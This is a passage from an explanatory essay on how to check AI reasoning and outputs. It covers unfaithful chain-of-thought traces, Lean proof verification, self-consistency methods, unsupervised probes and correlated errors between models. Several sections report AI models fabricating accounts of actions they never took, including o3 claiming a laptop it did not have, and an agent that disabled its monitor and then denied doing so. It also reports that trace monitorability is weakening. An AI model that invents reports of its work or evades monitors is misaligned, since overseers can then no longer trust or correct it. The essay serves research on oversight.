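| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, traces were least likely to acknowledge the hint that appealed to the model's own consistency. But the acknowledgment rate for the hint citing a professor's opinion depends heavily on the counting method. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes the phrase search, while Claude had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by Claude's count and first by the phrase search.

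DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in both Chen's and Young's experiments, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% in Chen's to 75% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some answers may also have changed to the hinted option by chance, and Young would have counted these as influenced by the hint. So the finding that traces leave out real influences holds for models up to early 2026, but no single percentage describes how often this happens. Neither experiment covers the much stronger closed models of late 2026.

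People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

### Coherent arguments for incompatible answers

Few real questions contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X.

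One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the team asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning trace that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, so the river cannot be south of the salt flat. It correctly answered No. In a separate conversation, the team asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. This time the model wrote that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, and it answered No again.

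Neither trace contradicts itself, and someone who saw only the second might find it pedantic but defensible. But the two traces apply different rules. The first compares hemispheres, a rule that would make the answer to the second question Yes. The second treats "south of" as meaningless between continents, which would rule out the first trace's comparison. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Someone who asked each question once would therefore get two Nos about 62% of the time.

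The full experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, each of which answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. The errors also had to follow a general lean towards Yes or No on similar questions. The worst model, GPT-4o-mini, was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a short trace, was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%. When Claude was allowed much longer traces, its rate rose slightly, and it invented reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

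The lowest rates may be too high because some questions are ambiguous. A model that consistently treated "south of" as meaningless between continents could honestly answer No to both questions about the river. Rates in earlier versions ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell after the team removed as many ambiguous pairs as it could. The team estimates that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is more than enough to explain the failures of the best models but not those of GPT-4o-mini. The main findings also held in six models when the team compared latitudes only for places at nearly the same longitude.

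A model might also answer inconsistently because the wording of a question affects which facts it recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the traces contained different facts for the two versions of the question, such as two release dates for one film, but made the same argument. But in a typical model, 18% of unfaithful pairs had the same facts and a different argument, which recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the eventual bias in the models' internal calculations before the trace began.

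In a second experiment, the team looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction. Readers can see this flaw in a single trace, unlike the flaw in the answers about the river, if they check the step and aren't reassured by the correct answer.

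Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. They also stress that most of the traces they examined were faithful.

### Actions that never happened

AI agents write reports of their actions as well as arguments, and the reports can be invented too. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, the model frequently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, including running code. Transluce found similar behaviour in the related models o1 and o3-mini.

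In one example, the model was asked how it had timed some code and where it had run it. Although it had no laptop, it replied that it had taken the measurements outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, and copied in the numbers. It also gave the versions of the operating system and Python, and said that no other heavy programs were running.

These details fit together. Apple sold that laptop with that chip and that much memory, and the version of Python was built for such chips. A person who recognised this might find the account more convincing, but a model trained on many descriptions of computers can produce matching details without having access to such a laptop. MI5 similarly invented a lorry accident to explain an agent's long silence. Lying suspects in the interview experiments often kept their accounts short, but a model can easily add detail.

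The practice continued after o3. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring program and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor" (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Logs, reruns and altered inputs

An agent asked for more detail about its work may only invent more. A log kept by the software that runs the agent is more useful, since it can record each command the agent issues, when it issued it and what came back. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 40 tests and they all passed. The log might contain no test command, or one that ended with three failures. If the log shows 40 passes, that is much better evidence than the agent's report, because a separate program recorded them as they happened. This holds only if the agent can't edit the log or switch it off. The log can't show why the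 agent did something or whether the 40 tests were too easy.

Rerunning an agent's work checks the result, not how the agent got it. In another of Transluce's examples, a model asked for a random prime number invented actions and then justified its mistakes. A computer can test whether a number is prime, so a user who only needs a prime can ignore the model's account of how it found one. A colleague can also rerun an agent's analysis on the original data. If the figures match, they are probably right, even if the agent lied about having calculated them. If they differ, the agent may still have been honest, since the data or the software could have changed. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, can't sensibly be repeated, so an investigator needs the log.

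An auditor can test whether a model's stated reasons were the real ones by altering the input. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications, and its traces mention only income and debts. An auditor submits 200 applications twice, changing only the applicant's postcode the second time, and 30 decisions change. Because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, the auditor also submits 200 applications twice with no changes, and four decisions change. The postcode evidently matters, though the auditor could not have learned this from any single trace. The auditor could then alter the income to see whether that stated reason affects the decisions.

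These tests can expose an unfaithful trace, but passing them does not prove that a trace is faithful. A model could always pick the place with the longer name as the more southerly and write a plausible geographical argument each time. It would answer both versions of every question consistently and pass the test of reversed pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that their behavioural test can't establish how a model works internally. They also cite Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

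This matters for one of the team's proposed remedies, penalising a model during training when it gives the same answer to opposite questions. The model might become more faithful, or it might just learn not to contradict itself where researchers check. The team cites some evidence of a broader benefit, from work in which training a model to be consistent about one type of bias also reduced eight types that the training had not covered. Researchers would still need tests that the training did not include.

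OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. A confession can alert an investigator to a problem in an answer that looked correct. But a report of no wrongdoing comes from the same model that did the work, so an investigator still needs to check it against the log.

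### When the model needs its written steps

Many researchers think traces are worth reading despite these failures. A person multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand has to write down intermediate results, and anyone who reads them will see real stages of the calculation. Likewise, if a model can't do a task without written steps, the trace must carry information that the model uses to reach its answer. The experiments with hints used multiple-choice questions, many of which a model could probably answer without a trace, so they may underestimate how much a trace shows about harder tasks.

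*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that developers should monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It acknowledges that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, as every known oversight method does, and recommends using it alongside other methods. A monitor can be useful without a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as the trace gives a warning often enough.

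The experiments offer some support for this. In Young's results, traces were more likely to acknowledge hints that involved rule-breaking than hints from a professor or a supposed earlier answer. Young also cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor looking for misconduct might therefore do better than the average rates suggest. But models that had learned in training to exploit hints hardly ever mentioned doing so. A trace can also include every step of a calculation and still omit why the model chose that calculation.

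Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning steps by removing some. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes cutting a trace off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the answer is already settled halfway through, the later steps did not produce it. More recently, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time. The models did two easy tasks, judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school-level word problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained with rewards for reasoning well depended much more on their steps.

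A low figure doesn't mean that the trace is false. If one sentence states that 17 × 3 is 51 and the next uses 51, removing the first may have no effect. The model may also redo an easy step without writing it down. But the result fits the argument about difficulty, since a model has little need for written steps on easy tasks.

The argument therefore depends on which tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing, and that is changing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A ten-minute problem was therefore hard enough that earlier models'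 traces had to carry real information, but GPT-6 Astra could solve it without writing anything down.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the institute's own account of the study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a trace, which increases as the underlying model improves, and how well it can control what its trace contains, which some kinds of training increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the opportunity to monitor models through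 their traces might be fragile.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Internal checking can be enough for a mathematical proof, which is valid if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by accepted rules. The proof doesn't have to match anything outside itself, so it doesn't matter whether the author was honest, or even a person. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof spells out its steps so precisely that a small program called a kernel can check them all. A fluent but false argument, like the one about "careful examination", would fail this check because it is missing steps.

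On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it was written as 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities did not need to trust Alpöge, Claude or any account of how the two had worked.

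They did need to trust the checking programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and links to reports on bugs in it from that August. Lean, which de Moura created, now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Any remaining bugs would most likely be in the software that translates and runs it, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another language, because the same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

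As with witnesses, agreement between kernels is strong evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. Con-leche and con-ron use the same method, and the official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's soundness, so these kernels are not fully independent. Kernels that other people wrote separately also accepted the Riemann proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is important because someone could add the desired conclusion as an axiom, and the proof would then be worthless even though every step followed from the axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib, the shared mathematics library the proof builds on, was identical to the official one.

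Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

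People would notice that mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement also required c to be smaller than a, it would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. A kernel would accept a short proof, and someone who read only the title might believe that the file proved Fermat's theorem.

A file can also prove a real result that is weaker than its reader assumes. Xena reports that, of 290 theorems OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

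The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis served as an external record for Alpöge's proof because other people had written it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement for Mathlib, and experts had examined the version there. After Alpöge released his proof, the community put that statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, so that nothing in his 17 million lines could alter its meaning. Two programs then confirmed that his theorem had the same statement.

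Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This evidence is reasonable because a mistake in such an intricate list would probably make the statement false and so impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a definition that made the theorem easier than the real one, so someone still has to read the definitions.

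## Treating an AI's agreement with itself as a sign of truth

Few everyday questions have answers that a Lean kernel can check, and many have no answer key either. If a model answers a million questions for a company, nobody can research them all. Researchers have therefore tried to find the truth from agreement alone. Some ask a model the same question repeatedly, some compare its internal responses to a statement and to the statement's negation, and some ask several models. These methods rely on a version of Lewis's argument about witnesses, that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so answers that agree are probably right. The argument still works only if the answers are independent, and answers from one model, or from models trained on much the same text, often aren't.

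### Asking the same question ten times

A language model generates each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used this variation to look for hallucinations in articles written by GPT-3. The method samples several responses and checks whether they agree with a statement in the original article. If a model has learned when a bridge opened, it will usually repeat the date, but if it hasn't, the date will probably change. The method needs no database and no access to the model's internals.

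Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before comparing them. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, and if so, they go in the same group. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

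SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum covers all the groups. (The main version of the method uses the model's own probabilities to work out each share, but counting answers performed about as well.)

One of the paper's examples asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose that seven of ten answers give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, two give KRAS G12D, and one gives something else. The entropy is

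−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers are KRAS G12D, there is one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0, exactly as it would be if all ten were right.

The method can therefore catch guesses that change when the question is repeated, but Farquhar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. They tested it on trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic, using models that are now old. On average, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative method. There were also false alarms. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB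 launched its digital service, the model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the program treated these as different answers.

Newer tests have been less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.58 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.82 for its own combination of 31 signals. The result comes from the developers of a competing method, but it is hard to dismiss because semantic entropy is one of the 31 signals. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability, where stable errors should be most common. More than 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Agreement between samples was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 and 0.52 for two small models.

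Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The students put each question to a model 50 times. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The likelihood ratio, calculated from the other columns, is how many times more often a model gives the same answer at least 80% of the time when its majority answer is right than when it is wrong.

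| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement is at least 80% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 52% | 59% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 was the largest of the three models and agreed with itself most, but its agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was correct. Learning that it had nearly always given the same answer would raise a reader's confidence in that answer only from 48% to 52%. Ding suggests, without having tested it, that training on human feedback concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate.

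Some of the agreement was unrelated to the science. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, and both models tested avoided option D whichever answer it held. A few questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so some of the "errors" may be correct. How well self-agreement indicates a correct answer also varies between models. In a much smaller test of 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time when it mostly agreed with itself, compared with 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

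Agreement was more useful for saving money. A program that stopped querying the model once its answers had converged used 60% fewer samples, and the majority answers were no less accurate. This works because the program only has to predict the model's later answers, and the earlier ones are good evidence of those.

Models can be even more stable when they work from data. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. Each model gave almost the same list on every run, but some of those lists had no gene in common with the list from standard statistical software.

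### Training a probe to avoid contradictions

When a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which may contain information that its answers leave out. A probe is a small formula that turns activations into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. Researchers normally train a probe on statements labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues trained one without labels.

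Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It first subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

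Here p(yes) is the probability that the probe gives to the version ending in "Yes", and p(no) is the probability it gives to the version ending in "No". The first term is zero when the two add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Without the second term, which penalises hedging, a probe could minimise the loss by giving everything a probability of 0.5. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if both are 0.5, and zero if one is 1 and the other is 0.

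Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and few other features inside a model are likely to. On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When the team tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

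The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In the evaluation, the team tried both and kept the more accurate one. This requires an answer key, but they also describe a way to choose without one.

### Any yes-or-no rule can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special claim to a low loss. (Sebastian Farquhar is the first author of both this paper and the one on semantic entropy.) The proof takes any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and builds a probe from it:

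p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

Substituting these values into the loss gives

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) is h. The second is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. The loss can't be lower than zero, so every such rule minimizes it.

For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every question that starts with "Is" and "No" to every question that starts with "Are". For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", it gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0. For "Are cats mammals?", it gives p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1. Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero because each pair of probabilities adds up to one and has no uncertainty. Reversing the rule would correct these two answers, but neither version would do much better than chance on a large mixture of questions.

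A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. It uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 1 and near 0 alike. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p with 1 − p for both versions of every question leaves the loss unchanged, because each pair's sum is still the same distance from 1 and the probabilities are just as close to 0 or 1. A probe that answers everything correctly therefore has the same loss as an otherwise identical probe that gets every history question wrong.

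The theorems show that false solutions exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word every time.

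A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character, Alice, described in the text as an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinions were random, but the probes mostly learned to predict them instead of classifying the review. In a third experiment, Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then also misclassified those texts. A model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the team had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

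The team also compared contrast-consistent search with a standard statistical method that finds the largest source of variation in the activations and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracy would explain, so the consistency condition probably contributed little to the original results. The probes seem to find whatever feature distinguishes the texts most strongly, which is sometimes whether they are true.

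Farquhar and colleagues (2023) expect later methods to have similar problems even if they impose stricter consistency conditions. A model that has learned to predict what different people write probably represents many people's beliefs, and a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be as consistent as a scientist's. They acknowledge that this is speculation. They also note that their probes may not have represented Alice's opinion, but only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matched the one at the end.

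### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger condition than the absence of contradictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of examples as true or false and looks for labels that support one another. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

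To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It then adds up the results. The constant α sets the weight given to predictability.

Suppose the model has to label four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and two similar claims comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four consistent ways to label them. The labels that favour honesty and correct code score highest, because a model given one of them will predict the other. Labels that favour lying and cheating also follow a single rule, but the model assigns that rule a lower probability.

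Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on existing labels |
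|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human judgements) |

The method nearly matched an answer key and did better than ordinary human judgements. It guessed which of two blog posts a man wrote correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for five human annotators. The team also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

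Wen and colleagues attribute most of this success to mutual predictability. Removing the check for contradictions made little difference to how well the method recognised misconceptions. But without the check, the method nearly always failed at comparing replies, because it could make the labels perfectly predictable by giving every example the same label.

The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the team invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because that preference is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The original version also has to fit all the labelled examples into the text a model can read at once, so the team modified it to train the assistant. They add that people must still check whether the model has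 interpreted an instruction as intended.

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain both the gains and the limits. It defines a set of answers as coherent if the original model assigns them a high probability together. Choosing the most coherent set therefore relies on what the model learned from its training text, which is a good guide if that text reflects how the world works. But if most of the text repeats the same myth, the most coherent answers may well repeat it too.

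*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tested the method on predicting the opinions and preferences of different people. It compared the method's labels with less coherent labels that were equally accurate. Models given the coherent labels did better on all four sets of questions, by about eight percentage points on two opinion surveys. This is good evidence that coherent examples help a model work out a general rule, but weaker evidence that the rule will be the right one, since coherent labels that reflected a different rule might teach that rule just as well.

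Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for cases in which a model finds the wrong rule. They tested contrast-consistent search, but replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a substitute that takes less compute. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a character randomly endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem. In another test, they asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

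The methods were also roughly as confident on political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as on arithmetic. Someone without an answer key would not notice any of these failures, because the labels would look orderly and confident. Canavan and colleagues warn that people would most want to use such methods when they have no answer key.

### When different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models in pairs on 14,042 four-option questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per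 question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Suppose that two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions and will choose the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agree on will be wrong about 2% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of questions, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on will be wrong about 8% of the time, roughly four times as often, even though each model is as accurate as before.

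Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter baseline that accounted for how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected under that baseline.

Kim and colleagues found that errors were more alike when models came from the same company, had the same basic design or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This affects the common practice of using one model to grade another, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. As a result, the judges in the experiment overrated models weaker than themselves.

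Later work has estimated how much independent evidence a group of models provides. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of AI judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for partly correlated results.

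| Source | Number of answers | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

In the second study, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected to happen less than once. Adding more judges with the same weaknesses would not have corrected those errors. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that, in a simple model of such voting, shared errors set a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot reduce.

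A vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

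The value of agreement can also depend on what the models agree about. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched companies' annual reports for financial limits set by their lenders. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed the limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had found one, but they also found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. The study estimates that all four systems missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that contained one. Because the readers were also AI models, they may have shared some of the systems' mistakes.

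People who see only the models' answers can easily mistake agreement among them for reliability. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human experts' agreed classification. Before discussing their differences, the experts had agreed with one another less than the models did.

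### A common source without a deceiver

The officers of B.1.a worked hard to make their agents' reports agree, but AI models can agree without anyone arranging it. If the same false date appears on thousands of web pages, two companies that have never been in contact can train models on those pages, and both models may repeat the date. Because both answers come from the same source, they are little better as evidence than one answer repeated.

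Similar training methods can have the same effect, and so can a question with one especially tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key also make models look more alike than they are, because models that give the right answer are all marked wrong. The study of rough estimates checked for this and found possible errors in 5.5% of its answers. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so these errors were not the main cause.

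An obvious remedy is to choose models that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten sets of questions, but often by less than one answer in a hundred. The largest improvement was 4.3 in a hundred, on a very hard exam where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions in a hundred unanswered.

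Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity may help so little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 13% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 11%, but halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 5.5%. In experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that share rose slightly.

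### Contradictions as proof of error

Consistency checks are still useful, because contradictory answers can't all be right. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, it has made a mistake, and a program can detect the contradiction without comparing the numbers. Likewise, if two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and a person can look into it.

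Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of opposite claims to measure how often two models share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. An observer without an answer key can see these six contradictions, and so knows that the models share an error on at least 6% of pairs. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are then consistent, and the observer cannot tell them from correct ones.

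The team applied this check to 15 models with openly available weights. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

Checking for contradictions catches the fewest mistakes when a model has learned to be consistent. Probes trained on both claims in each pair often got both wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Training a model not to contradict itself may therefore make its mistakes harder to find without making them less common.

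## Checks that do not rely on consistency alone

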